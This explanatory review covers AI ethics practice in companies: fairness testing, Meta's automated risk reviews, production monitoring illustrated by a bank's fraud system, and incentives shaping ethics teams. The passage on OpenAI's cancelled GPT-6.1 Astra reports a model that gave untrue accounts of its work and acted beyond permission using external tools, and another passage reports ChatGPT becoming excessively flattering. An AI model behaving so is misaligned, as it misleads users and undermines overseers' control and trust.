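These studies probably differ more because of who took part than because of when they were done. Fairness specialists describe procedures, while a mixed group of engineers at one software company describes improvisation. Boufaied and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners in a range of roles, also found that teams checked fairness inconsistently. That study shares a researcher with the South American one, so the two are not fully independent. Better tools might help ordinary teams catch up. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen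 (2024) assessed existing fairness-testing tools and concluded that they needed to be easier to use, better documented and more configurable.

### When the purpose or the data are wrong

Suppose the hiring company tests its software against managers' past ratings of the people they hired. Of 100 men and 100 women, 60 of each did good work, but the managers gave good ratings to 60 men and only 40 women. Software that predicted the ratings perfectly would show no errors for either group in the test, but it would recommend only two women for every three men. Comparing selection rates would reveal this difference, although the team could not tell from the comparison whether the ratings were at fault. In the earlier example, the selection rates looked acceptable and the error rates revealed the problem, so a team that runs only one of these tests can easily miss a problem that the other would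 reveal.

If the purpose is wrong, both kinds can fail. If a company scored applicants by their facial expressions in a video, and those expressions had nothing to do with how well people work, the scores would be little better than random numbers. Random numbers treat all groups alike on average, so the software could pass every fairness test while rejecting thousands of people for no reason. To find the problem, the company would have to check whether the scores predict how well people work, as well as comparing groups.

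To catch such problems inexpensively, one of Smith's experts suggested writing down in plain English what a rise or fall in a measure would mean for a stakeholder, then looking for ways to improve the measure without helping anyone. Another considered review by skilled people the best check on whether a model does what its makers intended, but found it slow and expensive.

Testing can also miss problems that appear only in conditions the team never tried. Several participants in the South American study said they had not thoroughly examined how their models would respond to large changes in the data, such as very different lighting. Such changes can also make a system less fair. For example, a facial recognition system might work equally well for everyone in a bright office but much worse for people with dark skin in a dim corridor.

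### What reaches the reviewers

Reviewers who did not run the tests depend on the documentation. Deng and colleagues report that teams within a company often document their work to different standards, that it is unclear who is responsible for the documents, and that rapid changes to a model make the documents hard to maintain. Engineers often lack training in explaining fairness results to managers and compliance staff. A reviewer may receive a single average, or a report on last month's version, and be unable to tell that something important is missing.

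*Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an article by the American privacy campaign group EPIC, describes what a review before launch should do. Reviewers with different expertise consider the legal, ethical, privacy and security risks, who will use the product, and whom it will affect. The company then reduces the risks or changes course if they outweigh the benefits. Whether it does so depends largely on what happens if the reviewers object or haven't finished.

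### Meta's plan to automate reviews

People used to carry out nearly all of Meta's reviews for privacy and "integrity", which at Meta includes matters such as violent content and false information. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The assessments covered changes to algorithms, safety features and rules for sharing content, so the plan affected many products besides AI systems.

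Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, for example if the risks are new or the team wants more advice, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be accurate if most of those decisions are minor. But the system assesses a project using the product team's answers, and a team may not mention a risk it doesn't recognise.

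There is a reasonable case for the plan. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automated systems could reduce duplicated effort, though they also needed human checks. If reviewers spend most of their week approving trivial updates, automation could give them more time for difficult ones.

Meta's new default gives risk assessors less power to delay a product. Under the old procedure, an update could not go out until they approved it, so they could delay it just by not finishing their review. Now a person reviews most projects only if the product team asks. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, so a team has a reason not to ask.

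Audits might make up for some of this, depending on how many decisions auditors examine. Suppose Meta automates 900 of 1,000 reviews, and nine of the automated decisions miss a serious risk. If auditors re-examine a random 5% of the 900, the chance that they find none of the nine is about $0.95^9$, or 63%. They would catch more of the nine if they could pick out the riskiest cases.

NPR's report gives no figures for how many decisions Meta audits or how often human reviewers delayed or changed products under the old procedure. Without the second figure, outsiders can't tell how much protection that procedure gave. Any earlier checks on Meta's chatbots were not enough. EPIC points out that Meta changed the chatbots' limits only after several news outlets reported that the chatbots had engaged in sexual conversations with minors.

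### OpenAI's cancelled release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. It could complete more difficult tasks without human help than the company's earlier models. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) recounts that The Wall Street Journal broke the story and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It did poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. In particular, its reports to users about what it had and hadn't done were not always true. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.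 Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

A team can test for both weaknesses before release. To check honesty, for example, testers can compare a model's report with a log of its actions. The comparison with the predecessor also gave OpenAI a standard that the new model could fail. OpenAI only had to decide whether it was acceptable for a new product to be worse than the one already on sale, rather than how much deception is acceptable in general.

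The case shows that researchers' concerns can stop a finished and commercially valuable product a few weeks before launch. It is weaker evidence that a company would do the same when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. Customers have good reason to avoid an AI system that misreports what it did, so releasing the model could also have been bad for business. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Giving up one more release probably hurt the company less than it would have a year earlier.

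When a company cancels a model before release, customers and most independent researchers can't repeat the tests. Outsiders also can't tell whether everyone in the company supported the cancellation or safety staff won it after a long argument, and they can't count the models that narrowly passed.

The two cases are little help in judging which company is more careful. Meta was handling a constant flow of mostly small updates, while OpenAI was deciding about a flagship model. Much of what is known about Meta's plan also comes from leaked documents and worried employees, whereas an OpenAI executive explained that company's cancellation.

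### Is release review box-ticking?

Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which practitioners worried that limited time and staff would turn their work into a "check-the-box" exercise. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some of the company's past self-assessments had become this kind of exercise and missed significant risks. The same could easily happen when a product team fills in its own questionnaire, receives its own list of requirements and confirms that it has met them.

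GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear counterexample, but it is only one case. Half of the abandoned projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey also ended late, during retraining, evaluation or deployment, but ethical concerns never contributed to the decision to stop unless technical difficulties did too. Reviewers may find it much easier to stop a product that raises ethical concerns if it also works badly.

Smaller changes are probably more common than cancellations. One of Smith's experts described accepting a limited fall in readers' engagement to be fairer to the people who write posts. A change like that can help many users, but it won't make the news, so public cases understate what reviews achieve. They may also understate how often reviews fail, because a company has no reason to announce that it overruled its reviewers.

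Even a complete count of blocked products would be hard to interpret. If reviewers blocked nothing all year, they might have had no power, or product teams might have fixed problems in advance because they expected a strict review. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the versions teams first submitted with those they released, and by asking teams what they changed before submitting.

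## Deployment and monitoring after release

After a company approves a system for release, it still has to decide who can use the system, how quickly to expand its use and how to find and handle its mistakes. Suppose a bank trains a model to recognise fraudulent card payments and blocks them automatically. The bank will sometimes block a legitimate payment, perhaps while the customer is at a pharmacy counter.

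### Deployment controls

The bank can limit where the system acts. It could start with online purchases, where a customer can usually try again later, and leave out pharmacies and petrol stations. It also has to tell its staff what the model's score means. An employee who sees a high score beside a customer's name might treat it as a reason to close the account, but it is a poor reason because the score only predicts whether one payment is fraudulent.

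A staged release limits the damage from a serious fault. The bank switches the system on for 1% of payments, watches the results and then extends it. But a small first stage can easily miss faults that affect few people. Say the bank handles 100,000 legitimate payments a month, 5,000 of them from customers who have recently moved to the country. The first stage would include about 50 of these customers' payments. If the system wrongly blocks 3% of them, the bank should expect one or two errors, and if it blocks 9%, four or five. Chance could hide that difference. Putting more new arrivals into the first stage would give a clearer answer, but they would bear more of the risk of an unproven system.

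Human oversight has limits. A card-fraud detection system, for example, has to decide within seconds, so an employee can review a blocked payment only after the shop has refused the card. An employee who reviews 100 blocked payments in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, and never sees the fraudulent payments the system let through.

Customers can appeal only if the bank tells them that it blocked the payment, and an appeal helps only if the person who answers the phone can reverse the decision. If that person also records the outcome with the original payment, engineers can later count the payments that the bank blocked by mistake.

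*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes tying controls like these to measurable conditions. Each phase has three "gates", covering performance and safety, legal and procedural requirements, and carbon and water use. The framework sets out which results trigger a response, who must be told and when the company should return to an earlier version. Agreeing on this in advance could save staff from arguing about how serious a fault is while it harms customers. Catapang has published a plan for testing the gates but no results yet. Companies also need to have kept an earlier version they can return to, and fewer than half of those in the larger Finnish survey had a fallback plan.

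### From a signal to a correction

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and divided monitoring into six steps: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. At the bank, a team would choose which signals to follow and what range is normal. Software would record each payment, score and decision, compare the totals with the normal range and alert someone if they fell outside it. That person would look for the cause, and the team would correct the system or switch it off. The bank should also use what it learned when designing the next version, for example by adding a requirement and new test cases, so that the fault is not repeated.

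Software now does much of the detection and alerting, but people still do most of the setup and investigation. Finding problems can be slow. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One team had "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in a data source. Another took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data.

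Neither fault was in the model itself, so retraining alone might not have fixed either. Retraining can even make things worse if the bank labels every blocked payment as fraud, because its wrong blocks become training examples and the next version learns to block more payments like them. Fixing the system doesn't help customers it has already refused unless the bank contacts them.

### A stable average and a rising error rate

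Suppose the bank's system goes live in January. In the spring, a data supplier changes its address format, and the addresses of many new arrivals start to appear as missing. Around the same time, an update makes the system slightly more accurate for everyone else.

| Customers | Legitimate payments per month | Wrongly blocked in January | Wrongly blocked in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 95,000 | 1,900 (2.0%) | 1,615 (1.7%) |
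| New arrivals | 5,000 | 150 (3.0%) | 435 (8.7%) |
| All | 100,000 | 2,050 (2.05%) | 2,050 (2.05%) |

The error rate for new arrivals has nearly tripled, but the overall rate is the same. If a group makes up a share $s$ of all payments, a rise of $d$ in its error rate disappears from the average when everyone else's rate falls by

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,d = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 5.7 = 0.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

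Even without the improvement for established customers, the overall rate would have risen only to 2.34%, not enough to trigger an alarm set at 2.5%.

To notice the change, the bank has to know which payments come from new arrivals. It could use the date a customer opened an account or the country of a previous address, though it may have no comparable data on race or disability. In four of the seven focus groups, Leest and colleagues found teams that split their figures by categories such as country or type of customer, mainly to explain unexpected shifts. One team saw false positives rise in some groups and false negatives in others, and eventually traced the problem to an outage in a service it relied on. The same method can reveal unfairness, provided someone chooses the groups with that in mind.

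The bank also has to know which blocked payments were legitimate, but blocking a payment makes this harder to find out. If a payment goes through, the cardholder may later report it as fraud, but if the system stops it, nobody can observe what would have happened. Some teams in the focus groups dealt with this by not intervening in a small share of cases. One participant explained that their team made predictions for this "control traffic" but did not act on them. Other teams could not do this because of regulation or the risk of losses.

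Letting 1% of blocked payments through may give too small a sample for a small group. If the system blocks 500 payments by new arrivals to the country in June, 435 of them legitimate, the sample contains only five cases. The bank would learn more by messaging every customer whose payment it blocks to ask whether the payment was theirs. It should check who replies, because new arrivals may not understand the message.

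The company then has to decide when to raise an alarm. At January's rate, the system wrongly blocks about five payments by new arrivals a day. An alarm set at nine or more a day would go off by chance about twice a month. An alarm set at 200 a month would almost never go off by chance, but at June's rate the count would take two weeks to reach 200.

Anyone investigating a problem will want a dated record of every change to the model, its settings and its data sources. Companies often have this already. A participant in one focus group said their team tracked versions but did not automatically compare them with sudden shifts in the results.

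### What practitioners say they monitor

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent survey of this work, reported in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, most of them in Pakistan, Australia and the United States. They recruited 63 through social media and direct messages and 28 through Prolific. Almost half were machine-learning engineers or software developers, and two-thirds worked in teams of up to ten people.

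Of the 91, 70% had met problems in systems already in use. The researchers sorted the answers into seven types.

| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Model performance, such as falling accuracy | 38% |
| Slow responses | 25% |
| Infrastructure, such as too little computing capacity | 14% |
| Security and privacy violations | 11% |
| Fairness violations | 8% |
| Inconsistent or unreliable behaviour | 3% |
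| Poor accessibility | 1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they probably refer to all the problems mentioned and not to people.

About 77% said they monitor their systems. Automated methods were the most common (47% of all participants), followed by manual checks (19%) and user feedback (9%). Participants mostly described tracking accuracy, changes in the data, response times and computing resource use. Some also tracked security or cost, but few monitored fairness or accessibility.

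About three-quarters of people who monitored reported problems, compared with roughly half of those who did not. Monitoring may uncover problems that teams would otherwise miss, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong.

In the published results, finding and fixing a problem took one or two days for 44% of participants, less than a day for 16%, and three days or more for about 40%. These figures can cover only problems that people eventually found, so they would leave out the bank's June errors if nobody ever compared the two groups of customers. The results also do not include how often teams check their systems.

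Only 34% of participants, or about 31 people, answered the question about obstacles. Of the obstacles they described, 40% concerned the extra work and cost of monitoring, including false alarms that wear people out. Another 31% concerned setting up the monitoring, such as choosing measures and alert thresholds, and 21% concerned connecting it to existing systems. The remaining 8% concerned missing or poor data. For example, one participant found it hard to ensure fairness across subgroups because some subgroups had too few cases with known outcomes.

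### Performance and harm

The low share for fairness violations could mean they are rare or that few teams look for them. Every user notices a slow system, and a standard dashboard shows it, but a team may detect unfairness only by comparing groups. When Naveed and colleagues asked survey participants what they prioritise in monitoring, fairness and bias received 8% of the choices, not far behind model performance at 12%. Participants seem to care about fairness more than their current monitoring suggests.

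Performance measures also count errors equally even when some do more harm than others. If a bank wrongly blocks one payment for a cinema ticket and another for insulin, it counts each as one error. To monitor harm, the bank would have to record what the customer was trying to buy, whether another card worked and how long the block lasted. Some of this information is sensitive, so the bank would need to weigh its value against customers' privacy.

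A technical alert may have nothing to do with harm. For example, payments change every December because people buy presents, and this can trigger an alert. People within a company can also disagree about what counts as correct. Leest and colleagues describe data scientists who judged a model by whether its predictions matched the population, while business staff wanted a steady rate of actions. A bank manager who wanted a steady rate of blocked payments would have been satisfied in both January and June.

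### How complaints become ethics work

Customers may notice a problem that the bank's monitoring misses. In five of the seven focus groups, teams relied at least partly on the informal judgement of colleagues and other staff, or on what participants called "an angry phone call". Handling a complaint becomes ethics work when someone connects it with similar ones and asks whether the system is treating a group badly. That is unlikely to happen if the customer-service record contains only "card declined, resolved".

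Deng and colleagues describe practitioners at some companies who bring reports from customer-service and trust-and-safety teams into formal audits, and others who keep internal databases of user-reported incidents and model failures. But the researchers also find that companies rarely design their feedback channels with fairness or safety in mind, so the information that reaches these practitioners is often limited or indirect.

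*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the online marketplace eBay, examined 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Where feedback forms listed types of problem, they always included the quality of the output but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. The researchers also tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. Some participants who were given a serious problem to report first looked for a "report" option or customer support, because they thought the thumbs-down button was just a vote. A product team that reads only the comments attached to thumbs-down votes could therefore miss some of the most serious problems.

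Feedback can also cause problems. According to Frik and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had contributed. Users' comments then helped expose the problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes what is apparently the same episode and attributes its discovery to unstructured feedback from individuals. The problem was so serious and widespread that people caught it without a formal reporting system. A fault that affects 5% of users might not attract enough attention, so the paper proposes collecting individual reports of harm from a particular system and analysing them together.

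The number of complaints can fall while harm to a group grows. Suppose 5% of the bank's established customers complain after a wrong block, but only 2% of new arrivals do, perhaps because they are less sure of their rights. In January, the bank would receive about 95 complaints from established customers and three from new arrivals. In June, it would receive about 81 from established customers and nine from new arrivals. The total would drop from 98 to 90, and a manager could reasonably think the service had improved.

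Companies can also look for harms outside their own records. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) presents a method that automatically sorts large numbers of social media posts about AI to spot new kinds of harm. It can work faster than public incident databases, which depend on news reports or formal documents, but it can detect a harm only after someone posts about it.

Incident databases are more useful for learning from other companies' failures. The AI Incident Database, for example, links news reports to a description of each incident and names the alleged developer and deployer, and the people harmed. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the entries for people harmed have no fixed categories because submitters base them on their reading of the articles. A designer at another bank could look up earlier cases of wrongly blocked payments, but could not use the database to estimate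 how often they happen.

The databases also record some of what organisations do afterwards. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three databases and used a language model to classify the reported responses in 6,893 of them. An existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover all the responses, so they added categories for corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. More than three-quarters of the classified entries had at least one response from these new categories. Denial matters for monitoring because it can prolong harm by delaying the feedback that regulators and the public need. The researchers used one news article per entry and did not check whether organisations carried out the responses or whether the responses helped.

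These sources are all reactive, but they are still valuable because no team can choose signals for every possible harm in advance. The bank might never have thought to compare new arrivals with other customers if a new arrival hadn't called.

### What companies publish about use and harm

OpenAI's account of the update that made its model flatter users is an example of what a company can disclose after release. OpenAI identified a fault and one of its causes, which other developers can use. But users had already noticed the failure, so the account is weak evidence of how the company handles problems that nobody outside has seen.

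Companies also publish usage figures, but these are not evidence of safety. Naveed and colleagues' review includes examples from firms that sell monitoring tools. Superwise reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs, and Coralogix claims that over 4,000 teams use its product. Neither figure measures how many faults the tools found or missed. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, and most of those 45 are vendors' own web pages.

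A useful public report from the bank would give the number of payments it blocked, how many of those it later found to be legitimate, the rates for different groups of customers and the time it took to correct each serious fault. It would also explain how the bank looked for errors, because a company that looks harder will find more of them and could otherwise appear worse than less careful companies.

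### Frequent work on a neglected phase

Practitioners and researchers seem to disagree about monitoring. In the driving survey by Hladikova and colleagues, ethics came up most often in this phase. Catapang writes that most organisations are still reactive after release and invest too little in oversight, but gives no figures.

Both can be right, because a team that spends every Monday discussing last week's complaints does ethics work often, even if it compares error rates between groups only when someone complains. The focus groups are consistent with this. Leest and colleagues rated monitoring in four of the seven as early-stage, meaning that the teams relied mainly on manual processes and basic tracking that they rarely acted on. These teams described technical monitoring, but their monitoring of harm was probably no more systematic.

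Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers count people or models. In the 2025 survey, 77% of people said they monitor their systems. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, summarised by Naveed and colleagues, found that most models in use were not monitored at all. Someone who monitors two of ten models can truthfully say yes in the first survey and still add eight unmonitored models to the second.

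To find out whether a company catches problems itself or mostly reacts to complaints, researchers could take a sample of serious problems and establish when each harm began, when the company's own monitoring flagged it and when the first outsider complained. If complaints usually came first, the company was mostly reacting. Asking more people how often ethics comes up would not show this. Researchers would also need to know how often teams compare a system's results across groups when nobody has complained, and whether a particular person has to act on what they find.

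That method misses problems nobody has found. To include these, researchers could feed records with a known fault into a company's monitoring software and see whether it raises an alarm. The bank could do this with its payments from January to June. Realistic tests of monitoring are still uncommon. In their review, Naveed and colleagues found only nine sources that had evaluated a method or tool in live use.

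## Time, authority and handovers inside the company

When practitioners explain why they leave ethics work undone, they mostly blame how their company is organised. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, or three-quarters, people said their company gave ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. This figure counts studies, so the share of companies may differ. Many of the people interviewed did ethics work, so they were well placed to notice a lack of support and had some interest in complaining about it.

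Almost all of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys, and very little of it compares phases. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Vaast's before-and-after interviews did not test the effect of any particular change in a company. Practitioners can describe plausible causes from experience, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Suppose a software company is building a system that predicts which patients will miss a clinic appointment, so that the clinic can book two people into the same slot. Patients who rely on buses or work irregular shifts miss more appointments, so the clinic would double-book them more often. When both patients turn up, one has to wait. During design, the company could use the predictions to offer people transport or a better time instead. A week before launch, it can do little more than limit how often a clinic double-books the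 same person.

### Ethics teams without a product

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is a study of how such decisions get made. The researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. All of them worked on AI ethics at one of eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell to other businesses. Eighteen worked for companies with at least 80,000 employees. Most were engineers, researchers, or product or project managers, and five were contractors or volunteers. The researchers did not seek out legal or policy staff, or the product teams that the ethics staff dealt with.

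The ethics teams sat inside product or engineering divisions, in groups such as those running machine-learning infrastructure or internal tools. Some had their own engineers, managers and designers. "We had all of that stuff, but we didn't have a product," one participant said. The ethics teams had to find product teams that would work with them, and those that agreed often had a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare.

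Product teams involved the participants at different times. One participant said that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end, so the participant concentrated on fixes that were still possible then instead of recommending new data. Another had joined projects at various stages, with different levels of access each time. A third said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret. At companies with established release procedures, reviewers checked products at several points, and product teams had to think about possible harms in advance because they knew a review was coming.

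Ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, may change a product's features and launch date.

| Work | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Measuring fairness | One team built a fairness measure into the company's testing software, but could not make anyone act on the results |
| Quick fixes | Product teams usually preferred these, though one company's hastily added blocklist broke other systems |
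| Restricting a risky feature | A product team refused because the feature was a selling point, but accepted restrictions elsewhere |
| Problems that affect few users | These were hard to justify, because managers judged projects by how many people they reached |
| Problems already in the news | Ethics staff temporarily gained much more control over the product |
| Fairness fixes that make the product perform worse and carry no legal risk | A product manager saw "virtually no way" to get these done |

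The title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that ethics work mostly succeeds when it also improves the product, satisfies regulators or prevents a scandal. An ethics team at the appointments company could probably measure how often the system is wrong for different patients, but to replace double-booking with offers of transport, it would have to persuade the product manager to sell a different product.

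### Deadlines and budgets

If the launch date is fixed, earlier delays shorten the work at the end. Suppose the appointments company plans 22 weeks for design, data and building, followed by eight weeks for testing and repairs. If the first part takes six weeks (27%) longer than planned, the time for testing and repairs falls by 75%, to two weeks. If the tests then show that the system is unreliable for patients with disabilities, the team has no time to collect better data.

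For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. One said product teams were rarely hostile but would reply, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." In two recent studies that Deng and colleagues review, practitioners said unreasonable time limits had reduced their bias checks to surface-level evaluations.

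Short planning periods mostly affect data collection. Product teams in *Minimum Viable Ethics* set goals for two weeks to three months at a time. A new dataset might take six months and contribute nothing to this quarter's goals, so the team can put it off every quarter without ever deciding against it. Budgets have a similar effect. New data, new labels and fairness evaluations cost money, and Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff without their own budget sometimes had to ask product teams to pay from project budgets.

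Staff shortages in ethics work can lead to further shortages. Deng and colleagues report that companies assign engineers to building models first, and that ethics teams especially lack designers, policy specialists and people who work with users. The remaining staff take on work outside their formal roles, which many studies identify as a major cause of burnout. Some colleagues see this and choose better-resourced work. Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe more dedicated ethics jobs, but still report far fewer staff for ethics than for core development.

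Companies set most of their own deadlines, so teams may lack time for ethics work because it has low priority. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said that during elections or public scandals, companies asked them to act fast and let them do whatever they thought necessary. If companies can find the time in an emergency, a later launch date alone might only give product teams more time for features. Deadlines also explain superficial testing better than they explain neglect of ethics during design, when a team has the most time left.

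### What staff are rewarded for

A company can lose money by launching too soon even though each manager has good reason to launch. Let $C$ be the cost of a delay, $p$ the probability that launching now leads to a serious failure, and $L$ what that failure would cost the company. The company should delay if

$$pL > C.$$

Suppose the product manager's rewards follow the company's results, but the manager has only a probability $s$ of still being responsible for the product when the failure comes to light. The manager then benefits from a delay only if

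$$spL > C.$$

If a delay costs \$200,000 and there is a 10% chance of a \$5 million failure, the expected loss from launching now is \$500,000, so the company should wait. But if the manager bears only 30% of that loss ($s = 0.3$), the manager's expected loss is \$150,000, and launching looks better. Neither calculation includes the hours that patients spend waiting, unless the company has to pay for them. These incentives push ethics work towards the period after release, because a failure that has become public is no longer just a possibility.

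For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Disastrous media coverage was one of the most common reasons their organisations acted. Eleven of the 26 did ethics work outside their official jobs, and one interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for deployment.

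In Ali and colleagues' interviews, companies were likely to judge employees by measures such as revenue or monthly users, so delaying a launch to investigate a concern could hurt an employee's chances of promotion. Early ethics work is at a particular disadvantage. If a designer persuades the appointments company not to double-book patients, nobody will complain about double-booking, so the designer will have no improvement to report.

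But the underlying problem may be measurement, since a company has to recognise good ethics work before it can reward it. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had been an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. The intern's team had to prove that leaving a feature alone would lose more money than restricting it, and the intern never saw evidence that strong. The conflict with business goals may also be smaller than product teams expect. Another interviewee often heard that fairness work would make models less accurate, but had not found this to be true in practice.

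Some ethics teams studied in *Minimum Viable Ethics* responded by setting joint targets with product teams, which gave both sides a reason to finish the work. Participants thought this made cooperation more consistent, but Ahlawat and colleagues did not measure whether the products became less harmful.

### Persuading and requiring

Ethics staff who cannot require changes depend on who is in the product team. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues would find out which team members had the most influence and make sure they were in the room when the results were presented. Another hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. These methods sometimes worked, but teams could treat similar problems very differently. Academics had repeatedly criticised one part of a company for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there, who did not work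 in ethics, said there had never been any need to consult the company's fairness team.

The power to require changes can move ethics work to an earlier phase. If a product cannot launch without approval, its team has a reason to ask during design what the reviewers will object to. Ahlawat and colleagues describe companies that began with optional reviews, which left ethics staff "banging on virtual doors", and later made them compulsory with the support of senior managers. This rough before-and-after comparison relies on the memories of people who wanted the review, and the researchers give no count of product changes before and after.

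Compulsory review also has limits. An ethics team at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures had three months to work on a major product before launch. One member remembered being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Where reviews did lead to changes, companies required essential ones before release and often left slower ones for later versions. Collecting better data, for example, could be put off until the next year.

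Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop during a machine-learning conference. One recommendation from the workshop was to let people at different levels of a company veto a product. The participants were self-selected and discussed an invented company, so the recommendation shows what people interested in the subject want, but not whether vetoes work.

The effect of authority is also hard to separate from the effect of supportive leaders. An executive who gives an ethics team the power to block a launch will probably also give it more staff, and may already have told product managers to take it seriously. Not everyone in the ethics teams wanted the final say. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants thought their job was to provide good information, and one said it was right for product managers to decide, because they also had to consider usefulness and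 cost.

### The risk of objecting

If no procedure allows staff to stop a launch, someone has to object in person. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Another interviewee had started the ethics work at a previous company. They left after realising that anyone who found a serious problem near or after launch might have to become a whistleblower without any protection. The situation was very stressful, and the people who had to tell a team to cancel its launch were often too junior to make that decision.

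Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. In Rakova and colleagues' study, a few people described stress related to their ethics work, and some left their organisations within about a year of the interviews, though the researchers do not say why.

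This risk may also delay objections. An employee who worries during design that double-booking will hurt poorer patients may decide to wait for test results. Those results would make the objection more convincing, but raising it would also be riskier because the company has by then built the system and an objection threatens the launch. The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not ask when people first had doubts.

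The interviews also cannot show how common retaliation is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, or too afraid to. A small survey in *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) suggests a less severe problem. Its 54 respondents said they were fairly comfortable raising concerns, although the six practitioners interviewed for the same study said the opposite. Fewer than two-thirds of the survey respondents were confident that anyone would listen.

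### Early and late consultation

Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when product teams consulted them while still working out the idea. But teams often came to them after training the model and shortly before deployment. By then, acting on a major suggestion meant rushing to change course, if that was possible at all. One interviewee thought most of the product teams' anger was about the timing of the advice and would disappear if the teams asked sooner.

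Late ethics reviews could become a cycle. A product team that asks for advice late receives objections that threaten its launch date, concludes that ethics reviews cause delays, and may then put off the next one for as long as it can. A required conversation during design could break the cycle, and many of the interviewees wanted senior managers to introduce one.

However, the early consultations may have gone well because of which teams asked for them. Teams that contact an ethics specialist at the start probably already care about ethics, and might have built a less harmful product without advice. If a company forced an indifferent team to hold the same meeting, the team might change nothing. A fair test would assign early consultation to some teams at random, which none of these interview studies did.

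### Training

A lack of training affects early phases because there are no results yet. Once the appointments system is running, an untrained engineer can see from a table that patients without cars wait longer. To predict this from a one-page proposal, the engineer has to know that a missed appointment can be a sign of poor transport. Product managers need similar knowledge to write a useful requirement.

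More than 120 studies in Deng and colleagues' review report that people, including some whose job is ethics work, lack the expertise or training for it. Training also matters in testing, because people misread results. In one of the studies, data scientists put too much trust in charts meant to explain a model's decisions, and talked themselves into accepting suspicious behaviour.

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025), a paper on the 414-person survey described earlier, offers some statistical evidence that, in the design phase, requirements analysts who knew more about ethics principles also included them more often in requirements documents. The evidence is only suggestive, because the p-value was 0.0126 and correcting for the researchers' 16 tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0031. As with familiarity with governance initiatives, people may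 also learn the principles by doing the work.

Knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough. Deng and colleagues find that awareness of responsible AI has grown since 2019, yet studies from 2024 and 2025 still report that companies give it low priority. Engineers also can't learn from a course what their company hasn't decided. When someone Ali and colleagues interviewed recommended fairness tools, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Much of the useful training comes from mentors and colleagues at work, so it depends on people having time to help each other.

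### Information lost between teams

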